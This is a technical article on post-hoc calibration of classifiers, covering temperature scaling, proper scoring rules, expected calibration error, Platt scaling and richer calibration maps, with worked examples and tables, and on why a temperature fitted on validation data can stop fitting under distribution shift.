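# Tuning temperature, prior precision and noise scale on validation data, and what happens under distribution shift

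## Predicted probabilities, calibration and distribution shift

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained machine-learning model's predicted probabilities without retraining the model. Its simplest forms adjust a single number. In a classifier, that number is usually the softmax temperature, which makes all the probabilities more extreme or less extreme at once. In a Bayesian neural network it can be the precision of the prior over the weights, and in regression it can be the scale of the noise. Practitioners choose the number using labelled data held out from training. The method takes very little computation and tends to work on data that resemble the held-out sample. A good deal of later research examines whether the chosen number still fits when the data change.

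### From logits to probabilities

A neural classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a model gives three classes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.66. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling the logits to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 raises the confidence to 0.86 while keeping the classes in the same order. The scale of the logits therefore affects the confidence but not the predicted class, and nothing in the softmax guarantees that the scale is right.

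The usual standard for "right" is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that brought the subject to the attention of deep-learning researchers, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident at that level; if 92 are, it is underconfident.

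Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction at 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it always misses by 0.3 or 0.7, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. The definition above is the most common one, but it covers only the top class, which can be too weak. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. The doctor needs the 10% to be accurate as well. Stricter definitions require calibration for each class separately, or for the whole vector of probabilities at once.

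### Scoring a set of probabilities

Two scores judge probabilities against what actually happened, one prediction at a time. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the true class $y_i$ of each of $n$ examples:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts, is a squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, with $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest:

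$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Some authors also divide by $K$, which changes the scale but not the ranking of models on a given task. Lower is better for both scores. They differ most on confident mistakes. The NLL has no upper limit, and a single probability of zero on a true class makes it infinite. Lane notes that a few wrongly labelled examples can therefore dominate it. The Brier score is bounded, so no single example can affect it as much.

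What recommends both is that they are proper. In the version of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in some distribution gets the best expected score by reporting exactly that distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. (Gneiting and Raftery maximise scores; machine-learning papers usually flip the sign and minimise losses.) Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.76 and a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69, so neither bravado nor caution pays. In general, if the true probabilities are $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected NLL exceeds its minimum by

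$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $p = q$. For the Brier score the excess is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$.

A proper loss measures more than calibration, though. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard split of the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that an ideal remapping of the model's outputs would remove, for instance by replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 if such predictions come true 80% of the time. Refinement error is the rest, and it reflects how well the outputs separate the classes. A correction that only rescales confidence can reduce calibration error, but it can't make a model that confuses cats with dogs any better at telling them apart.

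Researchers who want to report calibration alone mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If half the predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, while the other half have 0.6 for both, the ECE is 0.05, or 5%.

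ECE is easy to read, but it is not a proper score. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, a model that ignores its input and always predicts a 60% probability for that class has an ECE of zero. So does a model that always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. The NLL distinguishes them, at about 0.67 for the first model and 0.33 for the second. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that any model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative.

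Binning can hide calibration error because, within a bin, predictions that are too high can cancel predictions that are too low. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning never raises the measured calibration error, and constructed cases in which the binned error is zero while the true root-mean-square calibration error is at least 0.49. They also tested a VGG16 image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. After recalibration, its measured error was about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing only the number of bins can reverse the ranking of two predictors.

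ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Equal-width bins leave some nearly empty, while bins with equal numbers of examples become very wide where predictions are sparse. Lane adds that ECE tends to shrink as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration has not changed, which makes figures from datasets of different sizes hard to compare. ECE still has some value, and Lane cites an experiment in which cross-validation on 5,000 examples picked 14 bins, close to common practice. But a difference of half a percentage point in ECE between two methods deserves some suspicion, particularly if the results include neither the NLL nor the Brier score.

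### Where overconfidence comes from

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017, Guo and colleagues found that networks had become far more accurate but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, the ECE was 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet.

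Their explanation is based on the training loss, which is usually the NLL itself. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. For example, doubling the three logits from earlier cuts the NLL from 0.42 to 0.15 if the first class is the true one. But some predictions on new data are wrong, and if the third class is the true one, the same doubling raises the NLL from 2.32 to 3.95. If the true class is the first for 73% of new examples and the third for the other 27%, doubling the logits raises the average NLL from 0.93 to 1.17, even though the predicted classes stay the same.

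Guo and colleagues observed something close to this in a ResNet on CIFAR-100. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test NLL first dropped and then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network overfitted in its probabilities but not in its choice of class. They also found that ECE grew with depth and width, and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown that these factors cause miscalibration. Berta and colleagues make the more general point that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different times in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise that minimizes neither.

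This holds partly for newer models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a ResNet, a vision transformer and Llama3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In each case ECE reached its minimum early, then rose while accuracy gained little. Their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated at epoch 60 of 200. Examples on which it was still unsure then later received nearly as much confidence as the easy ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Llama3-8B answered 81.3% correctly with an ECE of 17.2%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been above 98%.

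A language model's calibration depends on its stage of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback damage that calibration even when they raise accuracy. When researchers ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, the error also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports underconfidence on easy sets and overconfidence that grows with difficulty.

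Recent image classifiers depart more sharply from the pattern. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer architectures (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and found all of them underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038). They suspect large-scale pretraining, heavy regularisation or the architectures themselves, but did not separate their effects. The ImageNet findings did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the convolutional networks, old and new, had both lower error and better calibration. Neural networks were generally overconfident in 2017, and many fine-tuned models still are, but overconfidence is no longer a safe default assumption. A given network may need correction in either direction, and finding out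 which requires labelled data.

### Held-out data and the kinds of shift

Those labelled data can't be the training data. When a network gets nearly all its training examples right, very high confidence on them appears justified, so a correction fitted to them would do little to reduce overconfidence. Practitioners therefore divide their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the temperature, and a test set for the final measurement. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. They explicitly assume that all three sets come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the validation NLL estimates the NLL on future data, so a setting that does well on the validation set should also do well on future data.

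Distribution shift is any failure of the assumption. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors in two ways,

$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanner, the images look different but the diseases do not. A model that had learned $P(Y \mid X)$ exactly would still give correct probabilities. However, calibration is an average over all inputs that receive the same confidence, so it depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to two kinds of image and is right on 90% of one and 70% of the other. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated. If the harder kind grows to 90% of the cases, the model's accuracy at 0.8 drops to 72%.

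Label shift means that the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change while each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms do not change. This can cause large calibration errors. If a model is calibrated on data in which half the patients are ill, then 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of illness are ill. At a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, only about 31% of the patients with that score will be. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers a mixed case, in which the frequency of illness changes differently in each age group but the symptoms stay fixed given illness and age.

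In concept shift, or concept drift, the relation between input and label changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of classifying news stories as local or world news. Two newspapers may receive the same articles, but a story that is local for one is world news for the other. Unlabelled articles would not reveal the shift, because their distribution has not changed.

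Finally, an input may belong to none of the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues fed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. No class is correct for such an input, so accuracy and calibration have no meaning, and the best a model can do is spread its probability across the classes instead of concentrating it on one. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" both for these inputs and for corrupted or unusual pictures of the familiar classes, which do have correct labels.

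In practice, different kinds of distribution shift tend to occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes chest X-ray data among its eight tasks, and these data combine a change of scanner with changes in the population and in how common disease is.

The common recipe does not account for distribution shift. The practitioner trains the network, freezes its weights, and then tunes a single number by keeping the value that gives the lowest NLL on the validation set. This number can be a temperature, which divides every logit, or a prior precision or noise scale, which enters the model elsewhere. The practitioner then uses the chosen value for every later input, whichever scanner or clinic it comes from.

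## How a single temperature is fitted

### From Platt scaling to one parameter

Temperature scaling grew out of a method for support vector machines, two-class classifiers that output a signed score $f$ instead of a probability. In 1999 John Platt proposed mapping the score to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, state it as

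$$P(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Af + B)}$$

Platt fitted $A$ and $B$ by minimising the NLL, but with softened labels. Given $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples, a positive example counts as $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ instead of 1, and a negative one as $1/(N_- + 2)$ instead of 0. With 100 positive examples, the positive target is about 0.99. The softening keeps the curve from becoming infinitely steep when the scores separate the classes perfectly. Lin and colleagues proved that the fitting problem is convex, so any minimum is global. Platt's published pseudo-code still sometimes returned a poor solution, and on one of the two datasets they tested, it averaged 589 numerical overflows.

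Guo and colleagues adapted the idea to networks with $K$ classes. Their most general version, matrix scaling, replaces the logit vector $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $\mathbf{c}$ holds one intercept per class. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of $\mathbf{W}$, so each class has its own multiplier and intercept. Temperature scaling drops the intercepts and uses the same multiplier, $1/T$, for every class:

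$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ grows, every probability approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the top class. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. This matters because some calibration maps have no neutral setting. According to *Beta calibration*, the logistic curve cannot leave a classifier's probabilities unchanged, so it can easily make a perfectly calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

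Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same one-parameter model in 1958 to test two-class forecasts. He fitted the model's multiplier to a set of forecasts and checked whether it differed from 1. Medical researchers still use versions of that test.

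### The condition that fixes the temperature

The algebra is simplest in terms of the inverse temperature, $b = 1/T$. Let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ for validation example $i$, and $y_i$ its true class. The validation NLL is

$$L(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{b z_{ik}} - b\,z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to $b$ gives $\sum_k z_{ik}e^{bz_{ik}} / \sum_k e^{bz_{ik}}$, which is the average of the logits weighted by the model's own probabilities $p_{ik}(b)$. The slope is therefore

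$$L'(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(b)\,z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the logit the model expects the true class to have, and the second is the logit it actually has. An overconfident model expects too much, so the slope is positive and $b$ has to come down. A second differentiation gives the curvature,

$$L''(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_{k \sim p_i(b)}(z_{ik}),$$

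the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities. A variance is never negative, so $L$ is convex in $b$. It is strictly convex unless the model gives every class the same logit on every input, in which case $b$ has no effect at all. Fitting the temperature thus comes down to one equation: the average expected logit must equal the average logit of the true class.

Suppose a two-class model gives a logit of 4 to the class it predicts and 0 to the other on every validation input. The log-odds are 4 and the confidence is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Only 90% of the predictions are right. The true class then has an average logit of $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, while the model expects $4\sigma(4b)$, or 3.93 at $b = 1$. Equality requires $\sigma(4b) = 0.9$, hence $4b = \ln 9$ and

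$$T = \frac{4}{\ln 9} = 1.82$$

After scaling, the confidence is 0.9 on every input and the NLL has fallen from 0.42 to 0.33.

Mattei and Loureiro rewrite the slope as the actual NLL minus the average entropy of the predictions, divided by $b$. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is the NLL the model would incur on average if its probabilities were right. At the fitted temperature the slope is zero, so the model's actual loss equals the loss its own probabilities imply. In the example, both are 0.33. Guo and colleagues start from the same condition and show that, among all assignments of probabilities that satisfy it, temperature scaling has the highest entropy.

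The equation does not always have a solution at a finite, positive temperature. If every validation prediction is correct, raising $b$ always lowers the NLL, so the best $T$ goes to zero. A single wrong prediction is enough to rule out a temperature of zero. Mattei and Loureiro say a perfect validation score could mean that the labels are a deterministic function of the inputs, but they think it more likely that the validation set was too small, in which case the fit makes overconfidence worse. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues instead mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution, which is given weight $1/(n+1)$. With 100 validation examples and ten classes, this caps the confidence at 0.991.

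The best $T$ can also be infinite. At $b = 0$ every class has probability $1/K$, so the slope of the NLL there is the average logit over all classes minus the average logit of the true class. This slope is zero or positive when the model's logits for the true class are, on average, no higher than its logits for a class picked at random. In that case, because the NLL is convex, it cannot fall as $b$ increases, and no finite temperature beats a uniform guess.

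### Computing it

Because the slope changes sign only once, repeated halving of an interval is enough to find the solution. Berta and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the trained network once over the validation set and store the logits and the labels.
2. Take the interval from $-16$ to $16$ for $\log b$.
3. Set $b$ to the value at the midpoint, compute the softmax of $b\,\mathbf{z}_i$ for every example, and evaluate the slope $L'(b)$.
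4. If the slope is positive, keep the lower half of the interval. If it is negative, keep the upper half.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 30 halvings, then set $T = 1/b$.
6. Divide the logits of every later input by $T$ before the softmax.

Thirty halvings determine $b$ to within a few parts in a hundred million. Only the first step uses the network, and the rest typically takes a fraction of a second. If a model's probabilities are available but its logits are not, the logarithms of the probabilities work equally well, since they differ from the logits only by a constant that cancels in the softmax.

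Faster optimisers can overshoot. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to choose its step, and in the example above the first step from $b = 1$ lands at $b = -0.16$, which means a negative temperature. Lin and colleagues prevent such jumps in Platt's problem by shortening any step that fails to lower the loss enough. Many software packages also minimise over $T$ instead of $b$, where the curve still has a single valley but is no longer convex. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, tested several implementations of temperature scaling in 1,365 experiments on tabular data. Guo and colleagues' published code raised the test NLL by 0.028 on average because it failed to converge, while a sound implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The published code no longer has this fault, but a disappointing result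 with temperature scaling may still be caused by the optimiser.

### What one number can and cannot do

Changing $T$ only rescales the logits, so it does not affect the predicted class or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only map of the form $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}$ that never changes a predicted class, apart from maps that also add the same amount to every logit. Any more flexible map that preserves the predicted class must therefore be nonlinear.

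They also collect proofs that temperature does what its users expect within a single prediction:

- The derivative of the entropy with respect to $b$ is $-b$ times the variance of the logits, so a higher temperature never lowers the entropy.
- The same holds for a much broader class of measures of uncertainty. In particular, the probability of the top class never rises with temperature.
- Among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To raise the entropy of the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 to 0.9, for instance, the smallest change in this sense is a temperature of about 2.7, which gives 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62.

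These results apply to one input at a time. The predicted class proportions, averaged over many inputs, may not become more even as $T$ rises. With three or more classes, changing $T$ can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At $T = 1$, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of 2.2, 1.9 and $-10$ give 0.57. At $T = 10$, the confidences are 0.38 and 0.44. A system that passes its least confident cases to a person may therefore pass on different cases after scaling.

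The larger limitation is that satisfying one equation doesn't ensure calibration at every level of confidence. Suppose half the validation inputs are as before, with log-odds of 4 and 90% accuracy. The other half have log-odds of 1, a confidence of 0.731, and the model is right on 73.1% of them, so they need no correction. NLL over the whole set is lowest at $T = 1.63$, where the first half has a confidence of 0.92, still slightly too high, and the second half has dropped to 0.65, which is 8 points too low. The fit weights each error by its logit, so an excess of 2 points at log-odds of 4 balances a shortfall of 8 points at log-odds of 1.

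In some settings a single temperature is enough. Berta and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. For any linear classifier that does better than chance on such data, the true probability of the positive class given a logit $z$ is $\sigma(sz)$ for some constant $s$, so the right temperature removes the calibration error completely. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an intercept. If the two covariances differ, their later paper on matrix scaling shows that the correct map has the form $\sigma(a_2 z^2 + a_1 z + a_0)$, which no temperature can reproduce. Mattei and Loureiro consider it a wide-open question why a single temperature works as well as it does on real networks.

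### The results of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with the richer maps and with two methods that assume no particular curve. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. These are their figures for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 validation images:

| Method | ECE | Test NLL | Test error |
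|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 1.50 | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 1.04 | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 1.05 | 27.82% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 2.56 | 38.77% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 1.44 | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 1.21 | 28.41% |

Vector scaling fitted nearly the same multiplier for every class, so its extra parameters did not help. Matrix scaling, with 10,100 parameters fitted on 5,000 images, overfitted so badly that the network became less accurate and worse calibrated. On CIFAR-10, where ten classes require only 110 parameters, it did almost as well as temperature scaling (an ECE of 1.0% against 0.83% for the same architecture).

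The advantage was less consistent outside image classification. On the 20 News collection of articles, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 8.02% to 4.11%, while histogram binning reduced it to 3.6%. On Reuters, the ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91% after temperature scaling, a difference too small to mean much. Temperature scaling can also correct an underconfident network, because the fitted $T$ can be below 1.

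All these figures depend on the paper's assumption that "the training, validation, and test sets are drawn from the same distribution". $T$ is fitted to satisfy a condition averaged over the validation inputs, so a different mix of inputs can require a different $T$.

### How much validation data, and which

Guo and colleagues' validation sets ranged from 872 examples for a two-class set of film reviews to 25,000 for ImageNet. The curvature of the NLL indicates how many are enough, because it equals the Fisher information about $b$, the standard measure of how much each example reveals about a parameter. If the rescaled probabilities are right, the standard error of the fitted $b$ is about

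$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,L''(b)}}$$

In the example with log-odds of 4, the curvature at the solution is $16 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 1.44$. The fitted temperature is $1.82 \pm 0.04$ with 5,000 validation examples, $1.82 \pm 0.09$ with 1,000, and $1.82 \pm 0.28$ with 100. The last corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points in the confidence. By a standard approximation, estimating one parameter from $n$ examples raises the expected NLL by $1/(2n)$ on average, or 0.005 for 100 examples. A few hundred representative examples are therefore often enough to fit a temperature, but a very accurate model needs more because its errors are rare and carry much of the information.

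The same approximation explains why matrix scaling fails. With 10,100 parameters and 5,000 examples, it gives an increase in NLL of about 1.0. The formula is unreliable with so many parameters, but the order of magnitude is right, since matrix scaling is 1.5 worse than temperature scaling in the table above.

Most practitioners have already used the validation set by the time they fit the temperature, usually to decide when to stop training. Guo and colleagues consider it acceptable to reuse the set. Berta and colleagues found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that fitting and evaluating the temperature on the whole validation set worked as well as splitting it, perhaps because there is only one parameter to overfit. In principle, $T$ should still come out a little low, because an epoch chosen for its validation score will look slightly better on that set than on new data.

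They also propose changing the stopping rule. Since $T$ will correct the scale of the logits, they fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the model from the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after scaling. Over ten training runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the training images held out, this gave a test NLL of 0.983. Stopping at the lowest ordinary validation NLL and scaling afterwards gave 1.015. Accuracy was about 73% either way, so the improvement was in the predicted probabilities.

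### Fitting by a different criterion

The NLL is the usual criterion, but practitioners could choose $T$ to minimise the Brier score or the ECE. Another option is to match the average confidence to the accuracy, a rule that Clarté and colleagues proposed in 2023 under the name expectation consistency. If some temperature makes the model perfectly calibrated, all four criteria accept it, given enough data. Otherwise they can disagree considerably. In the example with two halves, where 90% of the predictions at log-odds of 4 are right and 73.1% of those at log-odds of 1, they give the following results:

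| Criterion | Fitted $T$ | Confidence, first half (90% right) | Confidence, second half (73.1% right) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 4.1% |
| NLL | 1.63 | 0.921 | 0.649 | 0.463 | 5.2% |
| Average confidence = accuracy | 1.34 | 0.952 | 0.679 | 0.468 | 5.2% |
| Brier score | 1.27 | 0.959 | 0.688 | 0.472 | 5.1% |
| ECE | 1.00 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 4.1% |

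The NLL penalises confident mistakes most heavily, so fitting with it corrects the first half almost fully but makes the second worse. The Brier score penalises these mistakes less, so it gives a lower temperature. The ECE is lowest with no scaling, even though scaling improves the NLL noticeably. It also has a second, shallower minimum at $T = 1.82$, where an optimiser could get stuck. On real data, it jumps whenever a prediction crosses a bin edge. Since the ECE is not a proper score either, it is a poor target for fitting, and an NLL-fitted temperature that raises it slightly is not necessarily a mistake.

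With three or more classes, minimizing the NLL can move the confidence in the wrong direction. The previous section's model gave logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 on inputs whose true class was the first 73% of the time and the third 27% of the time. Its confidence of 0.66 was too low, but the lowest NLL is at $T = 1.23$, which reduces the confidence to 0.60. This happens because the third class had a probability of only 0.10, and only a higher temperature can raise it. Matching the average confidence to the accuracy would give $T = 0.79$, which someone who uses only the top-class confidence may reasonably prefer. According to Mattei and Loureiro, Clarté and colleagues found their matching rule competitive with the NLL on real networks and proved that it can do better in some synthetic problems. The NLL is the safer choice for a user who needs the whole vector of probabilities.

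### Richer maps

If one temperature is not flexible enough, a map with more parameters may fit better. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares matrix scaling to adding a fully connected layer to the network, which overfits when the dataset is small. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies a matrix to the log-probabilities and limits overfitting by penalising the matrix's off-diagonal entries and the intercepts.

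Structured matrix scaling, the method that Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues propose, begins with ordinary temperature scaling. It then fits adjustments to the diagonal, the off-diagonal entries and the intercepts, with a separate penalty on each group. The penalties weaken as the validation set grows, so with little data the method stays close to a single temperature. The 1,365 tabular experiments covered seven types of model on 65 datasets. The average changes in test NLL were:

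| Method | Change in test NLL |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.015 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.005 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.064 |
| Dirichlet calibration, default penalty | −0.009 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.021 |

On tabular data, structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat every other with statistical significance. When Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by dataset, they could not distinguish temperature scaling from no calibration, so its reputation from image classification does not fully carry over to tabular data. The extra parameters of structured matrix scaling help less on images. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling by 0.608. The old five-layer LeNet was an exception, with a reduction of 0.134 from temperature scaling and 0.273 from structured matrix scaling.

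A nonlinear map can add flexibility without changing any predicted class. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, apply the same increasing function $g$ to each logit. They call a map homogenizing if it never widens the gap between two logits, which for an increasing, smooth $g$ means a slope of at most 1. Their preferred version first fits $T$ in the usual way and then fits two more numbers, $a > 0$ and $m$, in

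$$g(z) = -\frac{1}{aT}\log\left(1 + e^{-a(z - m)}\right)$$

For logits far below $m$, the slope of $g$ is $1/T$, as in temperature scaling. Above $m$, the slope falls towards zero, so $g$ compresses the largest logits most. When $m$ is very large, $g$ becomes temperature scaling.

Qian and colleagues fitted these maps to five CIFAR-100 networks on 8,000 images and tested them on another 2,000. Temperature scaling had a higher ECE than the softplus maps (the family to which $g$ belongs) on all five. They also measured how well the entropy of the predictions separated CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers and classrooms, which belong to none of the model's classes. The version above matched temperature scaling on this task, while a version with no limit on the slope did worse. Limiting the slope slightly increased underconfidence. The test sets were small and ECE was computed with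 ten bins, so the ranking is more convincing than the size of the gains. Other researchers use a second network to set a different temperature for each input, which restores many of the parameters that temperature scaling removed.

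## When the best temperature changes with the data

A temperature $T$ fitted on validation data is sure to suit other data as well if two things are true:

- Dividing by $T$ gives the right probabilities at every logit vector $\mathbf{z}$, so that $\text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T) = P(Y \mid \mathbf{z})$.
- The relation of label to logits, $P(Y \mid \mathbf{z})$, is the same in the new data as in the validation data.

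Because the NLL is a proper score, if temperature $T$ gives the right probabilities at every $\mathbf{z}$, it also gives the lowest possible expected NLL for any mix of logit vectors. $T$ would then still be the best choice even if the new data contained far more difficult inputs than the validation set. But being right at every $\mathbf{z}$ is a strict requirement, and it includes logit vectors that never occurred in the validation set.

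### Groups of inputs that need different temperatures

Suppose a two-class model has log-odds of 2 for its predicted class on half the validation inputs and is right on 88% of them. On the other half, its log-odds are 6 and it is right on 90%. Before scaling, the confidences are 88% and 99.8%, so only the second half needs correction. The validation NLL is lowest at $T = 2.03$, which gives confidences of 73% and 95%. The first half is now 15 points underconfident, and the second is still 5 points overconfident.

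For new data with the same mix, 2.03 remains the best temperature. With other mixes it doesn't:

| Share of inputs with log-odds of 2 | Best $T$ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.03 |
| 10% | 2.63 |
| 0% | 2.73 |

If only the inputs with log-odds of 2 occur in deployment, keeping $T = 2.03$ gives an NLL of 0.44, compared with 0.37 without scaling.

The labels depend on the logits in the same way in every row of the table. An input with log-odds of 2, for example, always has an 88% chance of being classified correctly. The temperature fails to carry over because no single value is right for both kinds of input. A more flexible map could send log-odds of 2 to 1.99 and log-odds of 6 to 2.20, which would be right for both kinds and so for any mix of them. With enough validation data, a practitioner can avoid this kind of failure by fitting such a map.

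### Different inputs with the same logits

A richer map can't help if the relation between labels and logits changes. Covariate shift can cause this even though it leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ alone, because a network gives the same logits to many different inputs. The earlier model has a confidence of 0.8 on two kinds of image, but is right on 90% of one and 70% of the other. With equal numbers of each, the best temperature is 1. It rises to 1.47 if 90% of the images are the harder kind, and falls to 0.70 if 90% are the easier kind. The logits don't distinguish the two kinds, so no single function of them could be right for both mixtures.

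Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write out the general relation. If $\mathbf{z} = f(x)$, then in the new data

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\int_{x:\, f(x) = \mathbf{z}} P(Y \mid x)\, p_{\text{new}}(x)\, dx}{\int_{x:\, f(x) = \mathbf{z}} p_{\text{new}}(x)\, dx}$$

This is the average of $P(Y \mid x)$ over all the inputs that share the logits $\mathbf{z}$, weighted by how common each one is in the new data. It stays the same under every possible covariate shift only if $f$ is invertible, so that no two inputs share their logits. A CIFAR-10 classifier is not invertible, because it turns 3,072 pixel values into ten logits. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) likewise points out that a covariate shift for the full set of input variables may not be one after some of them are dropped.

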